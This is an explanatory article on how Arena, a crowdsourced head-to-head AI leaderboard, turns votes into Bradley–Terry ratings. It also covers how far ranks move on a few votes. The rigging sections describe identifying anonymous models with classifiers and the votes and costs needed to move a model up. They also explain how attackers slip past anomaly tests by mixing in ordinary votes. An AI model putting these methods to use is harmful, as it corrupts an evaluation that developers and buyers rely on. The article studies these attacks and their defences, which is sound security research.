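# Crowdsourced head-to-head rankings of AI models: how they can be gamed, and what their votes show about accuracy, toxicity and emotional intelligence

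## How head-to-head votes become a ranking

A crowdsourced head-to-head ranking sorts AI models by public votes. A visitor to a website writes a question, two language models (programs that generate text in reply to a prompt) answer it anonymously and side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer. A statistical formula from the 1950s then turns many thousands of these choices into one score per model. The best-known such site is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena.

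Language models are more usually compared with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Benchmarks are cheap to run, and anyone can rerun them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the project's founding paper, explains why the project took a different approach. Fixed questions can leak into the text on which developers train their models, so a high score may reflect memory. Multiple-choice questions are also unlike most ordinary uses of a chatbot, and many ordinary requests have no right answer that someone could write down in advance. A site where users bring their own prompts avoids most of these problems. LMArena reported that around 70% of prompts each month were fresh. However, because the prompts keep changing, the same test can't be repeated.

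### One vote from start to finish

A battle is one comparison between two anonymous models. The visitor writes their own prompt, which can be anything, and Arena draws two models and shows their answers as "Model A" and "Model B". A visitor who cannot decide can keep talking to both, but most do not. Chiang and colleagues counted an average of 1.3 turns per conversation in their first 243,000 votes. The visitor then presses one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It draws a new pair for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026).

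Chiang and colleagues asked voters to pick the better of two answers rather than give marks out of ten, because a large crowd of strangers would not all use the same marking scheme. A comparison needs no shared scheme, but the vote doesn't record why the voter preferred one answer.

Anonymity keeps people from voting based on a model's reputation. Arena also lets users choose two models by name and compare them, but its *FAQ* states that those votes do not affect the ranking. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into battles between two randomly drawn models, and it has counted those votes since May 2026. They introduced a bias towards the answer on the left and another towards models whose developer had also made the model used earlier in the chat. Arena now estimates both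 effects and removes them from the ratings.

The platform filters out some votes before it calculates the ranking. Users can ask an anonymous model who made it, so the platform uses a language model to find these conversations and discards them; LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) put them at under 4% of votes. The platform also keeps only a limited number of votes for the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of the total. To guard against false or careless votes, it drops users whose voting patterns are statistically unusual. It then fits the whole ranking at once from the remaining votes, so a single vote shifts the ratings of the two models in the battle and, very slightly, those of the models that have faced them.

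### From votes to ratings

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula behind the ranking in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor one strength score, and the difference between two scores sets the chance that one beats the other. If models A and B have strengths $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

where $P$ is the probability that a voter prefers A's answer and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Equal strengths give a probability of one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 1 without reaching it.

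Nobody can observe the strengths directly, so Arena estimates them by maximum likelihood: it looks for the set of strengths that would have made the actual votes most probable. In symbols, it maximises

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N}\Big(p_n^{\,y_n}\,(1-p_n)^{\,1-y_n}\Big)^{w_n}$$

Here $N$ is the number of battles, and $p_n$ is the formula's probability that Model A wins battle $n$. The result $y_n$ is 1 if Model A won and 0 if Model B won, and the weight $w_n$ corrects for unequal sampling of the models. At the maximum, each model's predicted number of wins against the opponents it met equals its actual number, with both counts weighted. A model therefore gains little from a run of easy opponents, because its predicted chance of beating them is already high.

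The strengths come out as small numbers, and Arena stretches them to look like chess ratings:

$$R_A=\frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\theta_A+c \qquad\text{so that}\qquad P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

$R_A$ is A's rating. The factor $400/\ln 10$, about 174, makes a 400-point lead correspond to odds of ten to one. The constant $c$ shifts every rating by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena set $c$ by fixing the rating of Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, at 1,114 points. A rating of 1,500 is therefore meaningful only relative to other ratings.

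The gaps between scores are small at the top. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the model in second place and 34 more than the one in fifteenth.

| Lead in rating points | Share of decided battles the leader wins | Decided battles between the two needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (first over second) | 51.0% | about 9,500 |
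| 10 | 51.4% | about 4,600 |
| 34 (first over fifteenth) | 54.9% | about 400 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 |

A person who sent one prompt to the first model and the fifteenth would thus prefer the lower-ranked answer 45 times in 100.

The 1952 formula does not allow for ties. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena counts each decided vote as two matches with the same result and each tie as one win and one loss, which amounts to setting $y_n$ to one half. If A wins 50 battles against B, loses 30 and ties 20, it has 120 wins in 200 matches, or 60%, which is a lead of about 70 points. Without the ties, A would have won 50 of 80, or 62.5%, for a lead of about 89. Counting ties therefore brings models closer together, and where there are many ties, the percentages in the table are strictly scores in which a tie is worth half a win. Because the likelihood allows only a win, a loss or a tie, a "both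 are bad" vote can enter it only as a tie, with the same effect as a draw between two excellent answers.

The strongest assumption is that one number per model is enough to predict every matchup. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula gives A a 76% chance against C, even if the two have never been compared. Real models are less consistent, and the gap between two of them can depend on the topic. Chiang and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with Meta's Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using a model judge (a language model that scores answers in place of a person). GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on Python game programming and 53.3% of those on film recommendations. Those win rates correspond to rating leads of about 585 and 23 points. Thirty prompts per topic give very rough estimates, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference.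 An overall rating therefore depends on what users happen to ask.

LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, originally ranked models with the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023). Elo gives recent games more influence, which suits a chess player who improves with practice. Most versions of a language model stay fixed after release, so there is no reason to favour recent votes. In December 2023, a second LMSYS post under the *Chatbot Arena* title announced the move to Bradley–Terry, which gave much more stable ratings and more precise margins of error. People still often call Arena ratings "Elo scores".

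### How certain the order is

Each rating comes with a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in 95% of cases. The arithmetic is the same as for an opinion poll. If two evenly matched models have met in 1,000 decided battles, the standard error of the win share is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends 3.1 percentage points either way. Near equality, one rating point changes the expected win share by 0.144 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the rating gap extends a little over 21 rating points either way. Four times as many battles would halve that margin.

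Uncertainty matters most for new models. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before a model joins the leaderboard. A model with only the minimum would have an interval of about 21 points, even if its opponents were well measured and equally strong. That is about as large as the gap between first and fifth place on the November list, which was 20 points.

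Since the intervals overlap so much, Arena publishes two ranks for each model. The raw rank is its position by score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst position that the intervals allow. The best is one plus the number of other models whose whole interval lies above this model's, and the worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above this model's lower end. If every model on the November list had an interval of 5 points either way, the second-placed model, at 1,520, would range from 1,515 to 1,525. The leader's interval would start at 1,522, so the second-placed model could be first. The two models at 1,512 would reach up to 1,517, so it could also be fourth.

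Even these intervals somewhat overstate how certain the ranking is. A rank depends on all the scores together, and about 20 of 427 separate 95% intervals would be expected to miss the true score. Chiang and colleagues also computed wider intervals that hold for all models simultaneously, which they noted a formal ranking requires. Their standard errors stay valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry formula is only approximately true, which is a strength of the design. Both kinds of interval account only for chance variation in which votes came in, not for errors that many voters share or votes cast in bad faith.

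Some pairs of models meet far more often than others, which further complicates the ranking. The founding paper's sampling rule deliberately favoured pairs where one more vote would reduce uncertainty most. In a simulation, this cut the votes needed to estimate head-to-head win rates from 6,800 to 4,400, but those needed to estimate the ratings themselves only from 17,200 to 16,400. Arena now describes its sampling of public models as typically uniform, with adjustments. The April version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave extra appearances for new and leading models as an example of an adjustment.

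The formula is only approximate, so frequent pairings would add precision but also pull the ratings towards their own results. The weight $w_n$ is meant to prevent that pull by counting each battle in inverse proportion to how often its pairing occurs. If A has met B 10,000 times and C 100 times, a vote between A and C counts a hundred times as much as a vote between A and B. A few votes in rare pairings then strongly affect the ratings, and LMArena saw wider intervals and more tied ranks when it improved the scheme in July 2025.

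This inverse weighting works only for pairs of models with some chance of being matched, so Arena's claim in its policy that the scores stay unbiased however it sets the sampling seems too strong. A model that Arena retired in 2024 cannot be matched with one from 2026, and two unreleased models are never matched, because the policy requires at least one public model in every battle. The order of such pairs depends entirely on shared opponents and on the formula being right. LMArena has released the ranking code as a free package, Arena-Rank, but publishes only a fraction of the votes, so outsiders can check only part of this.

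### From research project to company

Chatbot Arena collected its first votes in April 2023 under LMSYS, a collaboration of researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and other universities. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on some 50 models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the platform, counted over 3 million votes by April 2025. According to Contrary Research, the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica founded a company around the project that year with Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, who had started it as doctoral students. The company shortened its name to Arena in early 2026. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users, which is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. The text leaderboard alone had 9.2 million votes in November.

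Investors valued Arena at 1.7 billion dollars in January 2026, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), a notice from its law firm, Cooley. In October its valuation was 3.1 billion dollars, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena's income comes from selling evaluations to developers and businesses, and had reached a rate of 100 million dollars a year by June. Every major AI laboratory uses the ranking, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

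These sums are only indirect evidence of what first place earns a developer. The leaderboard page is better evidence, because it caters to people choosing what to buy. Beside each rating, Arena now lists the model's price and median cost per task, and it recommends one model as a "daily driver" with "near-frontier performance at 1/10th the price". A developer near the top can gain several places by adding ten points to its rating, which means winning about one or two more battles in a hundred.

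Whether a higher rank means a better model depends on how people vote. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge 160 battles from each of two model pairings again. The students didn't see the models' names, could check facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each battle. The crowd agreed with these experts in 73% to 83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. The paper attributes most of the difference to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Such mistakes make real gaps between models look smaller. In the crowd's votes, GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of its battles against the much weaker Llama 2 13B, compared with 87% and 89% in the two experts' votes.

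The agreement is decent, but it comes from two lopsided match-ups between 2023 models, and the voters were likely to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, according to the founding paper. The paper also focuses on helpfulness and leaves out safety. Arena has since added rankings that are not based on preference alone, including one for factual accuracy in July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026).

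The order on the leaderboard raises two questions. Can people with a stake in it change it unfairly, through false votes or through choices that break no rule? And when nobody interferes, what quality in an answer do voters reward?

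## False votes and the defences against them

The most direct way to change the ranking unfairly is vote rigging, which means voting to move a chosen model up or down regardless of the quality of the answers. The main safeguard is to keep the models anonymous. To promote a model, a voter has to know whether it is in the battle and which answer it wrote. If a site draws 129 models equally often, each one appears in about 1.6% of battles (2 in 129). A dishonest voter who can't recognise the model can only guess, and guessing hurts the model as often as it helps.

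This safeguard fails if the answers reveal which model wrote them. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that answers usually do. The researchers work at Google and four universities, and they include Arena's three founders. Four of the others had reported the weakness to Arena in August 2024. Arena's team then supplied a simulator, so the experiments did not affect the live ranking.

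### Recognising a model by its answers

Re-identification means working out which model wrote an answer that was meant to be anonymous. The crudest method is to ask the model. In a table of seven models, the best of five such questions got models to name themselves or their maker more than 90% of the time. In the paper's appendix, however, 8 of 21 models fell below 90% with the same question, and two of them never identified themselves. Models also tend to give only a family name, such as Llama, without the version. Since Arena discards conversations that reveal a model's identity, this method mostly threatens sites with weaker filters.

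The other method needs no cooperation from the model. Models answer the same prompt in different words and at different lengths, and Huang, Nasr and colleagues trained simple classifiers (programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into groups) to detect these differences. They collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 22 models. For each prompt and target model, they fitted a logistic regression, which gives every word a weight for or against the target. Half the answers came from the target, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

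The number of words in an answer alone gave 67% to 78% accuracy. Counting how often each word occurs, regardless of order, gave 92% to 96% on ordinary English prompts and more on mathematics, programming and some languages other than English. With the best type of prompt for each model, accuracy exceeded 95% for most models. These methods are very basic, and the group expected more elaborate ones to do better.

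The method works only if the attacker can question the models directly beforehand, which anyone can do with a model that is sold or free to download. Only developers can do this with their private variants, the versions they test under code names before release. A developer can also recognise text from any of its own models more easily, because it can keep records of what they write or build a hidden statistical mark into their text. It is therefore much easier for a developer to promote its own model than to demote a competitor's.

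### How many false votes it takes

Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated such an attacker to see how far it could move the ranking, starting from 1,670,250 real votes by 477,322 users. The attacker recognised the target model with 95% accuracy, voted for or against it when it seemed to be present, and otherwise didn't vote. The researchers recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 interactions, counting every prompt sent to the platform as an interaction, whether or not a vote followed.

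| Change in rank | False votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Third to first | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Last (129th) up one place | 126 | 10,000 |
| Last up four places | 381 | 24,000 |
| Last up fifty places | 1,304 | 85,000 |

The model in second place was an experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The 696 votes it needed were a small addition to the 20,071 it already had. However, the attacker had to send 45,000 prompts to cast them, because only about one battle in 65 included the target. The average user in the data had cast 3.5 votes, so activity on that scale from one account would be easy to notice.

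How far a false vote moves a model depends on how many votes the model already has. Suppose a model has fought $n$ battles against evenly matched opponents and gains $k$ false wins. Its share of wins rises by about $k/2n$. At 0.144 percentage points of win share per rating point, the gain in rating is roughly

$$\Delta R\approx\frac{k/2n}{0.00144}\approx 347\,\frac{k}{n}$$

By this estimate, closing the 7-point gap between first and second place in November 2026 would take extra wins equal to about 2% of the model's battles. That is about 400 wins for a model with 20,000 battles, but only 20 for a new one with 1,000. Waiting for more votes before listing a new model is therefore a defence against false votes. In the simulation, low-ranked models usually had fewer votes, and they needed on average only 30% as many false votes as high-ranked ones to move up a few places.

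The number of false votes needed to move a model also depends on its distance from the next one. According to the paper's text, moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but in the paper's own results, pushing OpenAI's GPT-4o from third to fourth took 3,125.

The vote counts in the table also look too low for a detector with a 5% error rate. Over 45,000 battles, such a detector should mistake another model's answer for the target's often enough to produce more than 2,000 misplaced votes. Yet the table lists only 696 votes, which is 1.5% of 45,000 and almost exactly the share of battles in which the target appears. The totals therefore seem to include only votes in battles where the target was present. The misplaced votes would give a defender more to find, but they probably would not have changed the outcome much. When the simulated attacker voted at random in battles without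 the target, it needed 192,000 interactions to move Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first, compared with 206,000 when it abstained.

### Rigging battles between other models

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes most battles. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) finds that votes in the other battles can also help the target, because the platform fits all the ratings together. A false vote for model B over model A lowers A's rating, and if A was just above the target, the target may pass it even though it wasn't in that battle.

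If all models are equally strong and every pair has met equally often, a vote for the target model over a rival, A, raises the target's score and lowers A's by the same amount. A vote for another model, B, over A lowers A's score by that amount but leaves the target's unchanged, so it closes the gap between the target and A half as much. The attacker can cast far more of these indirect votes, though, because many models may rank just above the target and each has its own battles.

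Min and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million historical votes covering 129 models. The attacker identified both models in each battle and chose whichever verdict, including no vote, would most help the target. One version of the attack used the full voting history, and the other used only the published ratings. In ideal conditions, where the attacker knew every model's name and nobody else was voting, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target by about 10 places on average with either version. Four methods that used only the target's own battles raised it by about 4 places on average.

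The 20,000 "votes" in this comparison correspond to what the earlier paper counts as interactions. An attacker who votes only in the target's battles would meet the target about 310 times in 20,000 interactions. One who votes in every battle may cast close to 20,000 votes, which leaves a much longer record.

| Conditions | Every battle, with full voting history | Every battle, with published ratings only | Target's battles only |
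|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Models unidentified in half of battles | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Target never drawn | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 100,000 votes from other users added | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| The 22 models from the earlier study as targets | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Small leaderboard with a trained classifier | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The figures are average places gained, and the last column shows the version in which the attacker abstains whenever the target is absent. The attack still works under several handicaps, including when the platform never draws the target. It is much less effective on the 22 models that Huang, Nasr and colleagues had studied, many of them near the top. GPT-4o mini, in fourth place, didn't move, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth. A few gained more, including one version of GPT-4 that rose from twelfth to fifth. The ten-place gains came from models that ranked around 92nd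 on average, where many similar models have close scores.

According to the abstract, "only hundreds" of rigged votes can improve a model's ranking. That may be enough to gain one place in a crowded part of the rankings, but it is a misleading summary of the main results. The smallest attack in the paper's table of vote numbers uses 5,000 votes to gain five places, or 1,000 votes per place. At 20,000 votes, each place takes about 2,000.

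The last row of the table comes closest to a real attack, because the attacker had to identify models with a trained classifier and did not know how the platform pairs them. The gains are respectable, but this leaderboard had only 25 models and about 23,000 real votes, under 2% of the full record, so each false vote had far more weight than it would in the full record. The target-only figure in that row also assumes perfect identification, which gives it an advantage over the other two.

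Min and colleagues also collected answers from Arena, in the mode where users choose the models and the votes don't count. Their classifier correctly identified the model behind 328 of 360 answers (91%). The test covered only three models, but the result shows that text from the live site is no harder to recognise than text from the laboratory.

### What an attack costs

Nobody can make rigging impossible, because a rich enough attacker could hire many real people to vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues therefore judge a defence by how much it adds to the attacker's bill, which they write as

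$$C=\left\lceil\frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}$$

$C$ is the total cost, $N$ the number of actions the attack needs, and $m$ the number the platform allows each account. The brackets around $N/m$ mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. The three prices are for one account, one action and the classifier that recognises the target.

On a site with no defences, an attacker needs only one account and actions cost almost nothing, so the main expense is the classifier, and most of that goes on sample answers. For each prompt, the group allowed for 50 answers of 512 tokens (word fragments) from each of 30 models. Ten were proprietary models at 5 dollars per million tokens and twenty were open models at 1.80 dollars, which comes to about 2.20 dollars per prompt, or 440 dollars for 200 prompts. This estimate assumes an undefended site, and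 Arena has always had some protection.

If the platform ignores votes on any prompt it has seen before, the attacker needs a new prompt and a new classifier for every interaction. This includes interactions that lead to no vote, because the attacker must choose the prompt before learning which models will answer. Moving the second-placed model to first then takes 45,000 interactions at $2.20 each, or $99,000. If each account is limited to 100 interactions, the attacker also needs 450 accounts, which would add $450 at $1 each or $9,000 at $20 each. Under the same rules, moving a model from fifth to first would cost $453,200, plus the cost of 2,060 accounts.

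In this calculation the ban on repeated prompts does almost all the work. It is also the step that later evidence weakens most.

### The defences one by one

**Rejecting repeated prompts.** The estimate of 2.20 dollars per interaction is based on the assumption that a classifier works only for the prompt it was trained on. Min and colleagues trained one classifier for 25 models on 4,000 prompts, and it identified the right model about 79% of the time on prompts it had never seen. At the prices above, its training answers would be a one-time cost of a few hundred dollars. The 99,000 dollars is therefore closer to the cost of an inefficient attack than to the minimum. The classifier is less accurate than one built for a single prompt, but moderate errors do little to stop an attack. In the simulation by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, raising the last-placed model fifty places took 1,246 votes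 with 100% accuracy and 1,383 with 90%. Rejecting repeated prompts should in principle have little effect on honest users, although a vote would be lost when two people asked the same common question. The defence also fails if a model's text carries a mark that the attacker can read.

**Login.** A platform can accept votes only from accounts tied to an email address, a social media profile or a phone number. Huang, Nasr and colleagues consider this the most effective way to raise the price of an account. Most honest users already have one of these, so the requirement costs them no money, but they may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. If they stop asking about health or relationships, for example, the ranking will reflect a narrower set of questions. The paper does not estimate this effect or the price of an account. Login does not stop an attacker who can buy accounts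 in bulk or recruit their owners.

**Rate limits** cap the number of actions per account or internet address, which forces the attacker to spread out. With 100 interactions per account, the attack on first place needs 450 accounts, and with 10 it needs 4,500. The group suggested basing the cap on ordinary use, such as the median, but that would restrict the busier half of honest users. A looser cap would affect few voters in a dataset where the average was 3.5 votes per voter. Rate limits have the same weakness as login, and the two defences depend on each other, because a cap per account does little to stop an attacker when anyone can open a hundred accounts for free.

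**CAPTCHAs** are small tests meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Commercial services solve them automatically for a fee, so they add a fixed cost to each of an attacker's actions. If the fee were one cent, 45,000 interactions would cost an extra 450 dollars, which is minor compared with the value of a high rank. Honest users would also have to complete an extra task to give unpaid feedback, and most conversations on the site already end without a vote.

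**A test for abnormal voters.** The platform can also look at how people vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues proposed to estimate from past votes how likely an honest user would be to make each of a person's choices. If these probabilities are $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the test statistic is

$$T=-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

A vote for a model that normally wins 80% of the time adds 0.45 to $T$, and a vote for its opponent adds 3.2. After twenty such battles, an honest user's $T$ would average about 20, and that of someone who picked at random about 37. The platform then simulates many honest voters and flags the real user if fewer than 1% of the simulated voters have a $T$ at least as high.

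The test caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but it did badly against those who followed the public ranking in these battles, since their votes looked normal. Min and colleagues found that their attack could also evade detection. When about 20% of its votes were ordinary ones, the detection rate dropped to 20%, while the target's rise in the ranking shrank by less than 15%. The version of the attack that relied only on published ratings was hard to detect even without ordinary votes mixed in.

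A 1% threshold also means that up to one honest user in a hundred fails the test by chance. Among the 477,322 users in the dataset, that could be almost 4,800 people. The risk is greater for people with unusual but well-founded judgement, such as an expert who notices errors that most voters miss. The test also has very little data on someone who has cast only three or four votes, so an attacker with many accounts can avoid detection by casting only a few votes from each.

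**Publishing slightly wrong ratings.** Attackers can imitate honest voters because the ranking is public. To counter this, the group added random noise to the published ratings and kept the true ones private. An attacker who copies the public order also copies its errors, so a second test checks whether a user's votes fit the published ratings better than the true ones. With more noise, the test caught more attackers, but more models moved out of their correct places in the ranking.

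Arena's ratings are so close together that adding noise to them would make the rankings much less accurate. If the platform added noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to each rating, two models 7 points apart would appear in the wrong order about 16% of the time. If those were the top two models, buyers and developers would see the wrong leader. The noise would also undo much of the benefit of Arena's open ranking code, because outside auditors could no longer reproduce the displayed ratings.

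**Discarding improbable votes.** A platform can filter individual votes rather than voters, which helps when an attacker has many accounts. Min and colleagues dropped every vote against a model whose predicted chance of winning was above a threshold. With the threshold at 90%, the two versions of their attack still raised the target model by 10 and 9 places. At 70%, they raised it by 6 and 7.

This filter badly distorts honest data. If one model beats another in 75% of honest battles, the 70% threshold removes the other 25%, and the favourite appears to win every time. The ranking then becomes nearly impossible to correct, because the platform discards the votes that contradict it. The filter also has no effect among the top models, where the ranking matters most. A 70% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 147 points, and the top fifteen models in November were within 34 points of each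 other, so no vote between them would be improbable enough to discard.

**Catching repetitive behaviour.** An attacker who waits for the target model to appear will abstain, or vote for a tie, many times in a row. Min and colleagues suspended such users by ignoring their next 200 votes. Even when the rule allowed 100 repetitions, it removed about 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained. The rule does little harm to honest users, since someone who only chats and never votes has no votes to lose. But attackers can easily escape it by varying their choices, and it doesn't address attacks that use every battle instead of waiting for the target.

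Correcting the rankings for writing style does not protect them either. Min and colleagues repeated their small-leaderboard test on a version that removes the effect of answer length, and the target models still rose by about four places on average.

Most of these defences work only in combination. Repeated-prompt rules and CAPTCHAs make each action more expensive, login and rate limits force the attacker to use many accounts, and statistical tests shorten the time each account can be used. The two papers measured several of the statistical tests separately, but neither measured how well all the defences work together on the live platform.

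### What Arena has in place

Before the collaboration, the platform already had Cloudflare bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, according to the published abstract by Huang, Nasr and colleagues. In 2025 it was adding Google's reCAPTCHA and a login. Min and colleagues also mention a daily limit on votes from each IP address. As of November 2026, Arena offered free accounts on its home page. An attacker can easily open many free accounts unless the platform ties each one to something scarce, such as a phone number.

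It is harder to find out what protects the ranking now. Huang, Nasr and colleagues referred readers to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* for the platform's security measures, but that document is now marked as out of date. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy explains how the company lists models, samples them and shares data, but doesn't mention logins, rate limits or the screening of votes. Although some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could stay just within a published threshold, it means outsiders have to take the strength of the defences on trust.

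The simulations also used data from a smaller site. The text leaderboard now has 9.2 million votes, over five times as many as the dataset, and 427 models instead of 129. Each false vote therefore has less effect in most cases. If the platform still drew all 427 models equally often, a given model would appear in about one battle in 214, but Arena has retired many of the older ones, so the rest appear more often than that. The figure of 45,000 interactions therefore indicates only the order of magnitude needed today.

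In January 2025 the operators said in the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. At least one anonymous bettor has claimed online to have rigged it for profit, using automated votes. The operators replied that their defences filter out such votes, but didn't say whether they had found these ones. The claim is unproven, and a bettor who made money may have just backed the right model. Still, the lack of confirmed cases isn't very reassuring, because successful rigging would look like ordinary voting and only Arena has the full records needed to search for it.

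### Betting on the leaderboard

Developers benefit from a higher rank, but cheating could damage their reputation. Betting gives people with no connection to any developer a motive to cast false votes. Users of Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts on future events, were already betting on the leaderboard when the first of these papers appeared. Mousterou (2025) recorded that on January 3, 2025, the odds of having the top model at the end of that month were 83% for Google's Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT.

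Polymarket has an open contract on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* reports that it pays out according to which company's model is highest on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on December 31. Castle sells bot-detection software, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but its account of the incentive is sound. A bettor gains as much from pushing a rival down as from pushing a favourite up, and the false votes need to escape removal only until the deadline.

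The cost formula shows when such a bet could pay. Suppose a contract trades at 20 cents and pays one dollar if a company finishes first. In an example from Castle, a campaign raises the probability of success from 20% to 70%, which makes each contract worth 50 cents more on average than the bettor paid. To recover 99,000 dollars, the bettor would need about 198,000 contracts, costing 39,600 dollars, and would have to buy them without driving up the price. Recovering 440 dollars would take 880 contracts. The defences therefore need to make an attack cost more than the market could pay out, even if they let some false votes through.

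Something similar may have happened in music. In June 2026 a song by Malcolm Todd briefly topped Spotify's daily chart in the United States while Kalshi, another betting site, was taking bets on whether he would have a number one that month. Traders had put the chance at about 2.5%. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already paid out on the original chart. According to Castle, there is no public proof that bettors bought the streams, and no evidence that Todd was involved.

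Arena has the same timing problem. It can find and delete false votes weeks later, which repairs the ranking but doesn't reverse a payout. Castle recommends that betting sites keep each market smaller than the cost of an attack, and delay settlement while the source is still checking its data for fraud.

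## How few votes decide the top places

First place can depend on a few votes even when nobody is rigging the ranking. When two models have almost the same rating, one honest voter's misclick may decide which of them leads. Researchers measure this weakness by finding the smallest number of votes already cast whose removal would change the leader.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyzed 57,477 public Arena votes on 64 models in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Removing two votes, or 0.003%, puts a different model first.

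### Finding the votes that matter

Nobody could find such votes by trying every combination. There are more than $10^{194}$ ways to choose 57 votes out of 57,000, according to MIT News, in *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*. Huang and colleagues instead gave each vote an influence score, which estimates how much the gap between two models' ratings would change without that vote.

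The score depends on how surprising the vote was and how much other evidence there is about the models. With $p_n$ and $y_n$ again standing for the first model's predicted chance of winning battle $n$ and the actual result, the surprise is the difference $y_n-p_n$. If a model had a 90% chance, a win gives a difference of only 0.1 and a defeat gives −0.9. With just two models, A and B, and $N$ battles between them, removing vote $n$ changes A's lead in strength by about

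$$\Delta(\theta_A-\theta_B)\approx-\frac{y_n-p}{N\,p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is A's chance of winning. Suppose A has won 52 battles and B 48. A's lead is $\ln(52/48)$, or 0.080, which is 14 rating points. Each of A's wins has a surprise of 0.48, so removing one cuts the lead by about $0.48/24.96$, or 0.019. The estimate is therefore that five removals would put B ahead. This is correct, since four would leave the models level at 48 wins each.

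With many models, a vote also affects models that weren't in the battle, through their shared opponents. The general formula is

$$\Delta(\theta_A-\theta_B)\approx-(e_A-e_B)^{\top}H^{-1}x_n\,(y_n-p_n),\qquad H=\sum_m p_m(1-p_m)\,x_m x_m^{\top}$$

Here $x_n$ is a list with 1 for the first model in the battle, −1 for the second and 0 for the others, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ pick out models A and B. The matrix $H$, calculated with one model's strength fixed at zero, adds up the evidence from all battles. The more evidence there is about a model, the less a single vote can change its estimated strength.

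The program sorts the votes by score and adds up the most damaging ones until the predicted gap changes sign. It then deletes those votes and refits the whole ranking. This took under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

The refit is necessary because each score is a straight-line estimate that assumes all other votes stay in place, so errors can build up when several votes are removed at once. Refitting shows whether removing the chosen votes really changes the ranking, but it can't find a smaller set that the search missed, such as votes that matter only in combination. Each published count is therefore enough to change the ranking but may not be the minimum.

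### Two votes, and what they were about

The top two models were both preview versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, known by their release dates, with 1106 ahead of 0125. In the two decisive votes, 0125 lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B in 22nd place and StripedHyena-Nous-7B in 45th. One user had asked how to package Python classes for installation, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a student's CV.

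Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which rated GPT-4's answer clearly better each time. Tamara Broderick, the paper's senior author, told MIT News that the voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

Such votes don't prove that mistakes are common, because the method looks for surprising results, which are often mistakes. Deleting the two votes wouldn't make the ranking more accurate either, because the 1106 version presumably also lost some comparisons it should have won, and a fair clean-up would have to remove those votes too.

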